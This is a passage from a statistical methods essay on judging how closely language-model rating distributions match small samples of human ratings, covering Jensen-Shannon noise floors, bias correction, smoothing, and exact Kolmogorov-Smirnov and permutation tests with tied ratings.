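With 20 respondents, this weight can depend on one person. Suppose one of the 20 practitioners chose option A and the other 19 chose option B, while the model gives A 15% and B 85%. The chi-square score is then 0.83 and the JSD score 0.98. If that one practitioner had also chosen B, χ² would be infinite and its score 0, while the JSD score would only fall to 0.92 (own calculation). The finding that models over-use rare options may well be true, but a chi-square score based on 20 people is weak evidence for it.

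Models do not always score well on JSD. In another experiment, Giarimpampa and colleagues compared models with annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025 and described the values of 1 − JSD as low in every year. In both experiments, calling a value high or low is a matter of judgment, since JSD has no threshold for a good match.

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) raises two problems with distances in general. The first is that the choice among them is often arbitrary. The direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence can change the conclusion, and the Wasserstein distance makes no sense for options without a meaningful spacing. The second is that, even after a researcher has chosen a measure, only values near the extremes can be interpreted on their own. An intermediate value such as 0.248 bits needs a baseline,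 for instance the value that another twelve people, or a perfect model, would have produced.

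## How large is the divergence when the model is exactly right?

Even if a model answers at random in exactly the population's proportions for an item, twelve of its answers will rarely match the ratings of twelve people. On a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly, two groups of twelve people give the same number of yeses only 16% of the time (own calculation). JSD can't be negative, so these mismatches don't cancel out, and its average over many pairs of samples is above zero even when both samples come from the same distribution. This average, the *noise floor*, is one baseline for the 0.248 bits in the running example.

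### The average size of the noise

Let p(k) be the true share of rating k, the same for people and model. Let p̂(k) and q̂(k) be the shares in a sample of n human ratings and a sample of m model answers. If the two samples are close, a second-order expansion of the logarithms in JSD leaves a sum of squares, in nats:

JSD(p̂, q̂) ≈ ⅛ · Σ [p̂(k) − q̂(k)]² / p(k)

The first-order terms drop out because both sets of shares sum to 1. The sample share p̂(k) varies around p(k) with variance p(k)·[1 − p(k)]/n, and q̂(k) does the same with m in place of n. The samples are independent, so the variances add, and the squared difference averages p(k)·[1 − p(k)]·(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by p(k) leaves 1 − p(k), which sums to K − 1 over the K ratings. So

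average JSD ≈ (K − 1)/8 · (1/n + 1/m) nats

With K = 5 and n = m = 12, this is 0.083 nats, or 0.120 bits. If the researcher reads the model's probabilities directly, the term 1/m disappears and the floor is half as high, 0.060 bits. With n = m = 30, the floor is 0.048 bits (own calculation).

Another derivation uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(k) · log p(k). JSD equals the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average of the two separate entropies. A small sample tends to look less varied than its population, so its entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. The averaged distribution is based on more data, so its entropy is too low by a smaller amount. JSD is therefore too large.

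Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, extended this argument to texts of unequal length. Their formula agrees with the one above when the samples are the same size. When the sizes differ, it understates the sampling error of the averaged distribution. It uses the error of a single pool of n + m words, but a plain average is noisier than the pool because it counts the smaller sample as heavily as the larger. For twelve ratings against an exact model distribution, the formula would give 0.120 bits, twice the value derived above (own calculation).

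The approximation doesn't contain the shares p(k), so it gives the same floor for every item with the same n, m and K. But with twelve ratings, the exact averages depend heavily on how much people agree (own calculation, in bits, summing over every possible outcome).

| Population shares of ratings 1 to 5 | Twelve ratings against twelve | Twelve ratings against the exact shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 0.148 | 0.077 |
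| 0, 8, 8, 25 and 58% | 0.106 | 0.059 |
| 0, 0, 0, 5 and 95% | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| All 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Approximation with K = 5 | 0.120 | 0.060 |

The floor is higher than the approximation when all five ratings are common, because the terms that the expansion drops matter when each rating occurs only two or three times. It is far lower when nearly everyone agrees, because most of the ratings never occur. Counting only the ratings in use improves the approximation, and K = 2 gives 0.030 bits, which matches the third row. But twelve people don't reliably show which ratings are in use, because a sample that small has a 54% chance of missing a rating that 5% of the population would choose (own calculation).

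Word frequencies are an extreme case, since a longer text always brings in more rare words. Shade and Altmann found that for such distributions the bias of ordinary JSD shrinks more slowly than 1/N, where N is the text's length. A rating scale has a fixed number of options, so the bias eventually falls as 1/n.

Adding more items doesn't lower the floor. Averaging over 798 phrases removes nearly all the random scatter, but every phrase still contributes a positive bias.

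### From JSD to a significance test

The floor is an average, and a single item can land well above it by chance. How far above is a question that an old test for counts already answers. The *G-test* compares each observed count O with the count E expected under the null hypothesis, using G = 2 · Σ O · ln(O/E). For two samples of equal size, the expected count of each rating is half the combined count, and the formula reduces to a multiple of JSD:

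G = 2(n + m) · JSD, with JSD in nats

Under the null hypothesis, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean, K − 1, gives the noise floor again. Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, worked out the mean, variance and distribution of JSD for random sequences. They wanted to cut DNA into stretches of uniform composition and needed to know when neighbouring stretches differed by more than chance would produce. *Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence* (2017) uses their criterion for the same reason, that two sequences with identical statistics produce a divergence close to zero, but not zero. *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (2022) summarises their two main results, a mean that falls as 1/N and a chi-square distribution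 for large N.

With K = 5, a chi-square variable exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. For n = m = 12, dividing by 2(n + m) = 48 gives 0.198 nats, or 0.285 bits, so a JSD below this is not significant at the 5% level. When the model's distribution is known exactly, the threshold is about 0.143 bits (own calculation). For unequal samples, the G-statistic corresponds to a JSD that weights each distribution by its sample size, so the identity above no longer holds exactly.

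By this threshold, the running example's divergence of 0.248 bits is compatible with a perfect model, but this conclusion is fragile. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) gives Grosse and colleagues' approximation for sequences of at least about 100 symbols, and the example has only 24 ratings. The p-value also depends on whether the calculation includes option 1, which neither the people nor the model ever chose. It is 0.082 with that option (four degrees of freedom) and 0.041 without it (three degrees of freedom).

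A permutation test avoids the approximation by reshuffling the 24 ratings between the people and the model. A reshuffle matches the observed JSD only if all five ratings below 5 land in the same group, which happens 3.7% of the time (own calculation). The 0.285-bit figure suits items on which people use the whole scale but is too strict for other items.

### The scores on the adjective-noun phrases

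The adjective-noun study has twelve human ratings per phrase and several JSD scores to compare with this floor. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but noise still affects the comparison in the same way. The model scores below come from Ross and colleagues' first study. The human figures come from their later study, in which they asked participants to answer by analogy with a familiar phrase.

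| Compared with the original human ratings | Privative adjectives | Subsective adjectives | All phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, log-probabilities | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B, twelve generated contexts | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Equal probability for every rating | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Resampled human ratings | 0.05 | not given | 0.04 |
| People told to use analogy (96 phrases) | 0.21 | not given | 0.16 |

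These scores are almost certainly divergences in bits. The model's log-probability score for "homemade cat" was 1.00, which is impossible with natural logarithms. If the scores were distances, resampling twelve ratings of a privative phrase should give around 0.2 rather than 0.05 (own calculation).

Llama 3 70B had the lowest overall score of the seven models, but it did poorly on phrases with privative adjectives such as "fake". On those phrases, a flat distribution, which is the same for every phrase, was closer to the human ratings than the model's distribution was. Two weaker models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored 0.18 on the same phrases but did badly on phrases with subsective adjectives.

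Rating twelve invented stories gave a worse score than reading the log-probabilities, 0.24 against 0.17. Even a model that was exactly right would score worse on average with the stories, because its twelve ratings add sampling noise to that of the human ratings, while the log-probabilities have no sampling error. By the approximation, this second sample adds 0.06 bits, most of the 0.07 gap. The exact averages suggest it adds less, about 0.01 bits where people nearly agree, as they do on most subsective phrases, and 0.05 to 0.07 where their ratings are spread out. Roughly half the phrases are of each kind, so noise could account for 0.03 to 0.04 bits of the gap, or about half of it (own calculation).

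On the privative phrases alone, the gap is 0.12, and noise of up to 0.07 leaves at least 0.05 unexplained, so the context method is probably worse on these phrases. The noise estimate is rough because it assumes that the model is right. If the model's distribution differs from people's, the added noise can be larger or smaller, and it is zero when the two have no rating in common. The estimate also treats the model's twelve ratings as independent, which they are not.

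Unequal noise also affects the share of phrases that count as a match. Ross and colleagues called a model distribution reasonably human-like if its JSD was below 0.25. By that standard, the log-probabilities matched people on 75.3% of phrases and the contexts on 61.4%. If people use the whole scale, a perfect model would exceed 0.25 on about 0.2% of items when read by log-probabilities and on about 8% when read from twelve sampled answers (own calculation, chi-square approximation). To treat the two methods equally, the cut-off would have to be higher for the sampled answers.

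The score of 0.16 for people told to use analogy is harder to interpret. Ross and colleagues use it as one of three reference points for judging a model, along with the resampled ratings and the best model's score. It is close to Llama's 0.17, but it is an imperfect human baseline because these people had different instructions and rated only 96 phrases, chosen because the original raters had largely agreed on them. They also found an analogy for only 56% of their responses, so a phrase with twelve respondents would keep about seven ratings.

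For twelve ratings against seven, the approximation gives a floor of 0.163 bits, about equal to the observed 0.16. The chosen phrases had fairly narrow distributions, so a floor of 0.04 to 0.14 bits is more realistic (own calculation). Noise could therefore explain between a quarter and nearly all of the observed divergence, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests showed no significant difference for any phrase. Noise is less likely to explain the average of 0.35 bits on phrases with "homemade", where people reasoned by analogy and reached very different answers for "homemade money" and "homemade currency".

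### Estimating the floor from the ratings

The approximation needs only n, m and K, so it is a useful first check on a published score, but it ignores how people's ratings are distributed. Resampling accounts for that distribution, and Ross and colleagues used it to get their 0.04 to 0.05. The researcher treats the twelve observed ratings as if they were the population, draws new samples of twelve from them with replacement, and computes the JSD.

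The floor depends on how many samples are drawn. In the running example, the divergence averages 0.059 bits between one resample and the original ratings, and 0.106 bits between two resamples (own calculation). The first figure is the right floor for a model whose distribution is read from its log-probabilities, and the second is right for a model that gave twelve answers. The score of 0.24 for generated contexts needs the second kind of floor, so a resampled value of 0.04 would be too low if it came from comparing one resample with the original ratings. Resampling also can't produce a rating that no one in the sample chose, which makes both kinds of floor slightly too low.

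A researcher can estimate the JSD that an exactly right model would get by simulating ratings from the model's own distribution. If the model gives ratings 3, 4 and 5 the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, a program draws twelve ratings from these probabilities thousands of times and records the JSD between each sample of twelve and the probabilities. The average is the expected JSD if the model is right, and the 95th percentile is a significance threshold that doesn't rely on the chi-square approximation. If the model's distribution is itself estimated from a finite number of answers, it is also uncertain, and the program has to draw both the human and the model samples from a common estimate.

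A third approach is to split the human raters at random into halves and compare the halves. This uses only real ratings, but it halves the sample size. With twelve raters split into two groups of six, the approximation gives a floor of 0.240 bits, which is twice the floor for twelve against twelve and four times the floor for twelve against an exact distribution (own calculation). If a model is compared with all twelve raters, using the split-half value as the human standard therefore makes the test far too easy. Because the floor is roughly proportional to 1/n, most of this error can be corrected by dividing the split-half value by two when the model is represented by twelve sampled ratings, or by four when its exact distribution is known.

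Some studies use both a formula and a split of the human data to estimate the ceiling, the highest correlation that the data allow. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked models to list properties of abstract concepts such as justice, sorted the properties into four categories, and correlated the category frequencies with those from people. In one experiment they had individual human responses, so they could correlate two independent groups of people. In the other they had only totals per word, so they used a standard reliability formula. The two methods agreed to within 0.02 where they could try both. The ceilings were about 0.92 and 0.97, and the best model reached 0.38, so sampling noise can't explain the gap.

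A new group of raters provides the most convincing comparison, but also the most expensive. Ross and colleagues say that they lack a replication of the original experiment and use resampling instead. A new group differs from the old one by chance, and possibly also because of how and when the researchers recruited it. The JSD between the groups is therefore a *human baseline* in the full sense, and it can be higher than the noise floor. When one group is split at random, the halves come from the same distribution on average, so the divergence between them is entirely noise.

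A score *below* the floor is a warning sign too. In their study of analogy, Ross and colleagues built a simple program that predicts a phrase's ratings from those of similar phrases. Its average JSD was 0.26, but fell to 0.17 when they let it return the stored human ratings for the 279 phrases in its training set. It scores exactly zero on those phrases because it reproduces the sample of twelve, including its chance variation. Averaging these zeros with a score of 0.26 on the remaining 519 phrases gives 0.17, so copying accounts for the whole improvement (own calculation). Ross and colleagues doubt that returning the exact distribution is humanlike.

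### Why a prediction can be closer to people than other people are

A second group of twelve people has sampling noise, but a model distribution read from log-probabilities has none. So even if both represent the population equally well, the model's distribution will be closer on average to the first group's ratings. The approximation gives an average JSD of 0.060 bits for the model and 0.120 bits for the second group. A table of the true population shares would also average 0.060 bits.

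A model can be clearly wrong and still have a lower average divergence than a second group of people. Suppose the population's ratings are spread evenly over the five options, while the model gives them 7, 7, 20, 33 and 33%. The model's average JSD from twelve human ratings is 0.141 bits, compared with 0.148 for a second group of twelve people (own calculation). When the groups are small, it is therefore a modest achievement for a model to be closer to people than they are to each other.

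Even a perfect prediction would also not correlate perfectly with survey results, because the results are themselves estimates. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions in a Baltimore survey before anyone had answered them. To find how high the correlation could be expected to go, they split the 1,161 respondents into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' results across questions.

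For average answers, the two halves of the sample correlated at 0.98, so the model's lower correlation of 0.71 reflects real error. For differences between full-time employed and unemployed people, the halves correlated at only 0.55, and the model's predictions correlated with one half at 0.51. Bafna and colleagues describe the model as predicting a half-sample about as well as the other half does. But noise in both halves lowers the correlation between them. A perfect prediction has no noise, so it would correlate with one half at roughly the square root of 0.55, or 0.74 (own calculation). By that standard, the model could improve by more than the gap between 0.51 and 0.55.

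The effect is largest when there are few annotators. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had three to five people label each of a set of statements about migrants as expressing solidarity, anti-solidarity, both or neither, with subtypes that brought the number of labels to ten. They treated the votes of three open models as a model distribution and compared it with the annotators' votes. The average JSD was 0.39, compared with 0.35 between random groups of the annotators and 0.69 when the model's answers were shuffled across statements. Single models, which put all their weight on one label, scored 0.47 to 0.50. Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement, though the three-model panel does not surpass the human baseline.

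The value of 0.69 shows that the panel's votes depend on the statements, but the comparison with 0.35 is much less favourable to the panel than it looks. Suppose a statement has four annotators and only two plausible labels, each of which half the population would choose. If the models are perfect, so that every model vote is also a random draw from this population, the averages are as follows (own calculation, in bits).

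| Comparison | Average JSD |
|---|---|
| Two annotators against the other two | 0.281 |
| Four annotators against one model vote | 0.351 |
| Four annotators against three model votes | 0.150 |
| Four annotators against the exact shares | 0.063 |

In this case, a perfect panel of three would score about half the human baseline, because the baseline compares two tiny groups of annotators while the panel is compared with all four. The real panel scored slightly above the baseline, at 0.39 against 0.35, so this comparison probably understates how far it is from the annotators. On the four broad labels, the difference is clear even without an adjustment, at 0.22 for the panel and 0.12 for the annotators. The example also casts doubt on part of the panel's lead over single models, because three votes diverge less than one here even though all the votes are equally good.

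### Subtracting the bias, and smoothing the counts

The simplest correction subtracts an estimate of the floor. In the running example, subtracting 0.120 from 0.248 leaves 0.128 bits. If the researcher counts only the four ratings in use, the floor is 0.090 and 0.158 bits remain (own calculation). The corrected value for a single item is unreliable because the noise is as large as the correction, and many items with small divergences will come out negative. The correction works better on an average over many items, provided that the negative values are kept, since setting them to zero would bring back the bias.

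For the adjective-noun scores, subtracting the resampled floor of 0.04 from Llama's 0.17 leaves 0.13. With the contexts, both distributions are noisy, so the floor roughly doubles to 0.08 and the score falls from 0.24 to 0.16 (own calculation). The two methods stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03. These are rough estimates, because the floor is exact only for a model that is right.

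A finding can also hold up after this kind of correction. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios (15 behaviours in 10 situations). The estimates correlated with survey averages across societies at 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the repeated model answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models' estimated differences between societies were also less than half as large as the measured ones, and still only 47% to 54% as large after a correction for survey noise.

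More refined estimators exist for related divergences, but they help little with a dozen ratings. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) uses a simple bias correction for common categories and replaces the formula with a polynomial approximation for rare ones. A category counts as common if its share is above a constant times (ln n)/n. For n = 12, this threshold is 0.21 times the constant (own calculation), so unless the constant is small, most categories on a five-point scale would count as rare.

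The other common remedy is to smooth the counts before computing the divergence. *Dirichlet smoothing* adds a constant α to the count of every rating, giving a rating with count c the share (c + α)/(n + Kα). In Bayesian terms, this share is the posterior mean under a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over possible shares, that treats all ratings alike. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses an estimator that adds such a constant only to the counts of the second distribution. This keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence finite, but the difference between the smoothed and true shares also introduces bias.

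JSD is finite without smoothing, but a rating with no votes probably has a true share above zero, which is a reason to smooth. With twelve ratings, though, the result depends mostly on α, the amount added to each count. Adding 0.5 to every count in both distributions lowers the running example from 0.248 to 0.120 bits, and adding 1 lowers it to 0.081 (own calculation). Smoothing pulls both distributions towards a flat one, which shrinks real differences along with noise. It does not subtract the noise floor, and 0.120 equals the approximate floor only by coincidence.

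Smoothing only the human ratings can penalise a model that agrees with every rating in the sample. If twelve people all choose 5 and the model puts all its probability on 5, the unsmoothed JSD is zero. Adding 0.5 to each human count raises it to 0.073 bits (own calculation). A prior based on the average distribution over all items would do less harm than a flat one, because it would give rarely used ratings only a small share. With any prior, the model's score and its floor are comparable only if the researcher smooths both in the same way.

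## How does a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test work on one item of a rating scale?

Single items scatter widely around the noise floor, so judging one item requires a significance test. The best-known test for ordered ratings is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which is based on D, the largest gap between the cumulative shares of human and model ratings.

In the running example, D is 5/12 and occurs at rating 4. Its p-value depends on whether the model's distribution is known or sampled, and on how many ratings are tied.

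### Known probabilities or sampled answers

The *one-sample* form compares the human ratings with a fixed distribution. It suits probabilities taken from a model's log-probabilities, because only the human ratings have sampling error. It also suits a distribution that the model has stated in percentages, if the researcher is testing that particular statement and not what the model would state if asked again.

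The *two-sample* form compares the human ratings with m answers sampled from the model and accounts for sampling error in both. It suits repeated answers, including those of reasoning models, and ratings given under different personas or contexts. Both forms assume independent ratings. Thirty digits written in one reply are not independent, and neither are twelve stories written in one conversation.

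For the one-sample form, a simple formula limits how often chance produces a large gap. Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary*, give it as the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart inequality:

P(D > d) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nd²)

The inequality holds for every sample size and every distribution, including one with jumps, such as that of ratings on a scale. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives d = 1.358/√n. With twelve human ratings, a D above 0.39 is significant at the 5% level, and with thirty the threshold is 0.25. The threshold is also a margin of error, so there is at least a 95% chance that all of the population's cumulative shares lie within 0.39 of those in a sample of twelve. Narrowing that margin to 0.10 takes 185 raters (own calculation).

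For the two-sample form, the usual large-sample rule rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if

D > 1.358 · √[(n + m)/(nm)]

With twelve ratings on each side, the threshold is 0.55. Collecting 100 answers from the model lowers it to 0.41, close to the 0.39 that would apply if the model's distribution were known exactly (own calculation). Extra model answers are easy to collect, but they can't remove the uncertainty from having only twelve people.

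The one-sample form also requires that the researcher did not fit the model distribution to the same human ratings. Cui and colleagues simulated samples of 100 from a normal distribution. When they tested against the true distribution at the standard 5% threshold, the test rejected it in 5.1% of samples. When they first estimated the mean and variance from the sample, the test rejected in none of 2,000 samples at the same threshold, because fitting had brought the two curves closer together. Re-estimating the parameters in every simulated sample brought the rate back to 4.4%. A researcher makes the same mistake by picking the temperature that best matches the human ratings and then testing the match on those ratings.

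### Counting the orderings

With small samples, the two-sample p-value comes from counting. If no two of the 24 ratings are equal, we can sort them from lowest to highest and trace a walk that goes up one step for each human rating and down one step for each model rating. The walk's height at any point, divided by twelve, is the gap between the two cumulative distributions there, so D is the walk's greatest distance from zero, divided by twelve.

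Under the null hypothesis, all 2,704,156 ways of arranging twelve ups and twelve downs are equally likely. To count the walks that reach height r, take each one at the moment it first gets there and flip all its later steps. A walk that would have returned to 0 now ends at 2r. Every walk that ends at 2r arises in this way exactly once, and there are C(24, 12 − r) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Doubling this number covers walks that reach −r. It also counts walks that reach both r and −r twice, so the formula subtracts those:

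p = 2 · [C(24, 12 − r) − C(24, 12 − 2r) + …] / C(24, 12)

The terms stop before the second number in the brackets becomes negative. For n = m = 12, this gives the following two-sided p-values (own calculation).

| D | p-value without ties |
|---|---|
| 5/12 | 0.26 |
| 6/12 | 0.0995 |
| 7/12 | 0.031 |
| 8/12 | 0.0079 |
| 9/12 | 0.0015 |
| 10/12 | 0.00020 |
| 11/12 | 0.000018 |

D moves in steps of one twelfth, so the p-value drops from 0.0995 at D = 6/12 to 0.031 at D = 7/12, with no values in between. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects only when D is at least 7/12, and it wrongly rejects a perfect model 3.1% of the time, even on a continuous scale. When n and m differ, the flipping argument no longer works, but Cui and colleagues give a recursion that counts the allowed walks.

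### What equal ratings do to the test

On a five-point scale, most of the 24 ratings are equal to others. These *ties* invalidate the count above, which assumes that each rating has its own place in the line. The seven people and twelve model answers that gave a 5 have no order, so the gap can be measured only after the walk has passed all nineteen.

In the running example, the pooled ratings are one 2, one 3, three 4s and nineteen 5s. The gap exists only after steps 1, 2, 5 and 24, and it is always zero after the last. A random walk of 24 steps reaches a distance of 5 at some point 26% of the time. To be at that distance after exactly five steps, it has to take all five in the same direction. In terms of ratings, the five lowest must all belong to the same side, the condition that also gave 3.7% for JSD:

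p = 2 · C(19, 7) / C(24, 12) = 0.037

For the running example, the textbook p-value is 0.26 and the exact one is 0.037 (own calculation), so only the exact p-value is significant at the 5% level.

The textbook two-sample test always errs towards rejecting too rarely, because looking at the walk in fewer places can only lower its greatest observed distance from zero. If people and a perfect model both spread their ratings evenly over five options, the test rejects on at most 1.3% of items, instead of the nominal 5%. It is weakest on items where people largely agree. If 95% of both sides' ratings are 5s, it rejects on fewer than one item in a million (own calculation).

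The problem is milder when the data can take many more values than a rating scale with four or five options allows. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) describes a radiation detector that sorts energies into bins, which creates ties. In the paper's simulation without any radiation source, 5% of the textbook p-values fell below 0.067, rather than below 0.05.

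### Exact tests for rating scales

When the model's distribution is known, the exact p-value can be calculated from it. Conover published a method for one-sided tests in 1972, and Gleser published one for two-sided tests in 1985. Arnold and Emerson (2011), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions*, implemented both in a package for the statistical language R. In one of their examples, three observations are all equal to 1, and the null hypothesis gives equal probability to 1, 2 and 3. D is 2/3. Only three 1s or three 3s would produce a gap that large, which is 2 of the 27 possible outcomes, so the exact p-value is 0.074. The textbook method gives 0.139.

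Suppose a model is known to give the ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.85. Compared with the twelve people in the running example, D is 0.27, again at rating 4. The p-value is at most 0.36 by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound and about 0.30 by the textbook method, but the exact p-value is 0.025 (own calculation). The bound is still valid on a rating scale, but it is too loose to be much use on an item like this.

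Software for continuous distributions can also get D itself wrong. Unlike the error in the p-value, this can make a model that matches perfectly fail the test. The software measures the gap both at each observation and just before it, but uses the reference distribution's value at the observation in both cases. This is harmless only if the reference distribution has no jumps. Arnold and Emerson give the example of the observations 0 and 1, tested against equal probabilities for 0 and 1. The match is perfect, so D should be 0, but R's standard function at the time reported 0.5. For the model above, this error would raise D from 0.27 to 0.58 and reduce the p-value to less than 0.001 (own calculation).

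For sampled answers, the exact method is a permutation test, as for JSD, but with D as the statistic. If there are too many reshuffles to count, a few thousand random ones give a good estimate of the p-value. Ties are not a problem because every reshuffle contains the same tied values.

However, counting is usually possible. *Efficient exact calculation of p-values* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) gives a recursion that follows the walk but applies the limit only at the end of each block of equal ratings. The paper also proves that the thresholds of the permutation test and the ordinary KS test converge in large samples, whatever the underlying distributions.

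A permutation test is exact, but it can return only a few different p-values. With the 24 ratings of the running example, the smallest possible p-value is 0.037, and the next smaller D, 3/12, has a p-value of 0.32 (own calculation). A p-value of 0.037 passes a 5% threshold but not the stricter ones needed when testing many items.

Another way to deal with ties is to break them at random. *Weighted Random Sampling over Joins* (2022) recommends adding uniform random noise to discrete data and then using the ordinary continuous test. This makes the textbook p-values valid, but the result now depends on the noise. In the running example, the noise puts the nineteen 5s in a random order, and D can only stay the same or grow. It reaches 7/12, which makes the result significant, in 23% of runs on the same data (own calculation). The paper notes that the effect of the randomness fades quickly as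 the number of possible values increases, but a five-point scale has too few values for that.

### What the software does by default

SciPy's *ks_2samp* assumes continuous data. Its "exact" method for small samples is exact only when there are no ties, and it gives a p-value of 0.26 for the running example. SciPy's general permutation function, with D as the statistic, gives 0.037.

In R, the default function returns 0.037. According to R Documentation's *ks.test*, it computes exact two-sample p-values, with or without ties, whenever the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000, which covers samples of up to 99 on each side. It has no exact one-sample method for ties, so a test against known probabilities needs a package such as Arnold and Emerson's.

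Older versions of R did not calculate exact two-sample p-values when there were ties, according to an earlier help text from the R Project. The large-sample formula used instead gives 0.25 (own calculation). Small samples now get the exact test by default, as Maechler, who helps maintain R, confirms in his exchange with Koncevičius, *Confusion about ks.test() handling of ties and exact vs approximate results*. He also confirms that a sentence still on the current help page, about ties always producing a warning, is out of date.

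Other programs handle ties in different ways. The numerical library NAG has a two-sample method that is exact only for continuous distributions, and the Java library Hipparchus adds random noise to small samples with ties. Dimitrova and colleagues compared their own R function with nineteen implementations and found that only the one R now uses was as accurate. If a study reports "a two-sample KS test" on ratings without naming the software and version, readers therefore can't tell how it computed its p-values.

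### Permutation tests on 498 survey questions

Hong and colleagues, who object to distances, propose testing each question instead. They took 498 contentious questions from American opinion surveys and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer as a member of a particular group, for example as someone from the Northeast. For each question and group, they tested whether the model's answers and the group's answers came from the same distribution.

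Their main statistic is Pearson's chi-square for two samples. Let c(k) be the share of option k in the pooled answers, and let O and O′ be the numbers of people and model answers that chose it. Then

T = Σ { [O(k) − n·c(k)]² / [n·c(k)] + [O′(k) − m·c(k)]² / [m·c(k)] }, summed over the options k

The statistic T compares each count with the number expected if both sides had the same distribution. Hong and colleagues found its p-value by permutation. In the running example, T is 6.3, and its p-value is 0.097 with the standard chi-square approximation and 0.037 with the permutation test (own calculation).

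At the 5% level, the permutation test rejected the null hypothesis on at least 75% of the questions for every group, not only for those that earlier work had found to be the worst represented, such as people over 65 and the widowed. GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so the result is dated, but the method applies equally to newer models.

The researchers also ran KS tests as an independent check, and these again found widespread differences. But they compared D with textbook critical values, which are too strict for multiple-choice answers. This makes the check conservative, so its rejections are more convincing than its non-rejections. The answers also include "Refused", which needs a place in the order for the KS test to work. For two samples of twelve, the table in the paper's appendix swaps the critical values for the two significance levels, listing 8/12 for the 5% level and 7/12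 for the 1% level.

Ties may also affect their finding that the model failed more often on questions that divided people. By the KS test, the share of groups with a significant difference rose from about 0.2 on the questions with the least varied human answers to about 1 on those with the most varied. Ties reduce the power of a textbook KS test most where people agree, so it would show some increase even if the model were equally wrong on every question. But ties can't explain the whole trend, because the share also rose with the permutation test, from about 0.35 to 1.

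### Choosing among tests for one item

Permutation gives a correct p-value for any statistic, so researchers can choose the statistic based on which differences matter to them. Like JSD, Pearson's chi-square and *Fisher's exact test* ignore the order of the ratings. Fisher's test adds up the probabilities of all tables of counts with the same totals that are no more likely than the observed one, and it needs no large-sample approximation.

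The *Mann-Whitney test* checks whether one side tends to rate higher. It estimates the probability that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human rating, counting ties as half. In the running example this probability is 0.71 (own calculation), and 0.5 would mean that neither side tends to rate higher. The *Brunner-Munzel test* uses the same probability but doesn't assume that the two sides have the same spread when the probability is 0.5. It therefore remains valid, at least in large samples, for the narrower hypothesis that neither side tends to rate higher.

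The *Kuiper test*, a relative of the KS test, adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other, while D is only the larger of the two. Dimitrova and colleagues found that on discrete data the Kuiper test detected differences much more often than the KS test, however they weighted the KS statistic.

Two invented items show how far the tests can disagree. In the first, the model's ratings are shifted upwards. Six people choose 3 and six choose 4, while the model answers 4 six times and 5 six times. In the second, people are split, with six choosing 1 and six choosing 5, while the model always answers 3. The p-values are as follows (own calculation, by permutation except where marked).

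| Test | Running example | Shifted model | Divided people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's chi-square | 0.037 | 0.0023 | below 0.000001 |
| Fisher's exact | 0.037 | 0.0008 | below 0.000001 |
| KS | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| KS, textbook | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Kuiper | 0.037 | 0.058 | below 0.000001 |
| Mann-Whitney | 0.037 | 0.0007 | 1 |
| Brunner-Munzel, t approximation | 0.017 | below 0.000001 | 1 |

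On the running example, all the permutation tests agree because the observed split, with all five lower ratings on one side, is the most extreme for every statistic. On the shifted item, the Mann-Whitney test has the smallest p-value of the permutation tests because it is designed to detect one side tending to rate higher than the other. On the divided item, its p-value is 1. The model's 3 is above half of the human ratings and below the other half, so neither side tends to rate higher, even though the people and the model never gave the same rating.

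The KS test is sensitive to both differences, but only weakly. A researcher who wants to know whether a model reproduces disagreement would do better with a permutation version of chi-square, Fisher's test or the Kuiper test. The Mann-Whitney test is better suited to a suspected tendency to rate too high or too low. The Brunner-Munzel p-values in the table are too small to trust, because the t approximation is poor with twelve ratings on each side. If every rating on one side is above every rating on the other, the test's estimated variance is zero and its statistic is undefined. A permutation version reduces the problem with the p-values.

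The researcher has to choose a test before seeing the results, because running all the tests and reporting the smallest p-value would produce more false rejections than the stated significance level allows.

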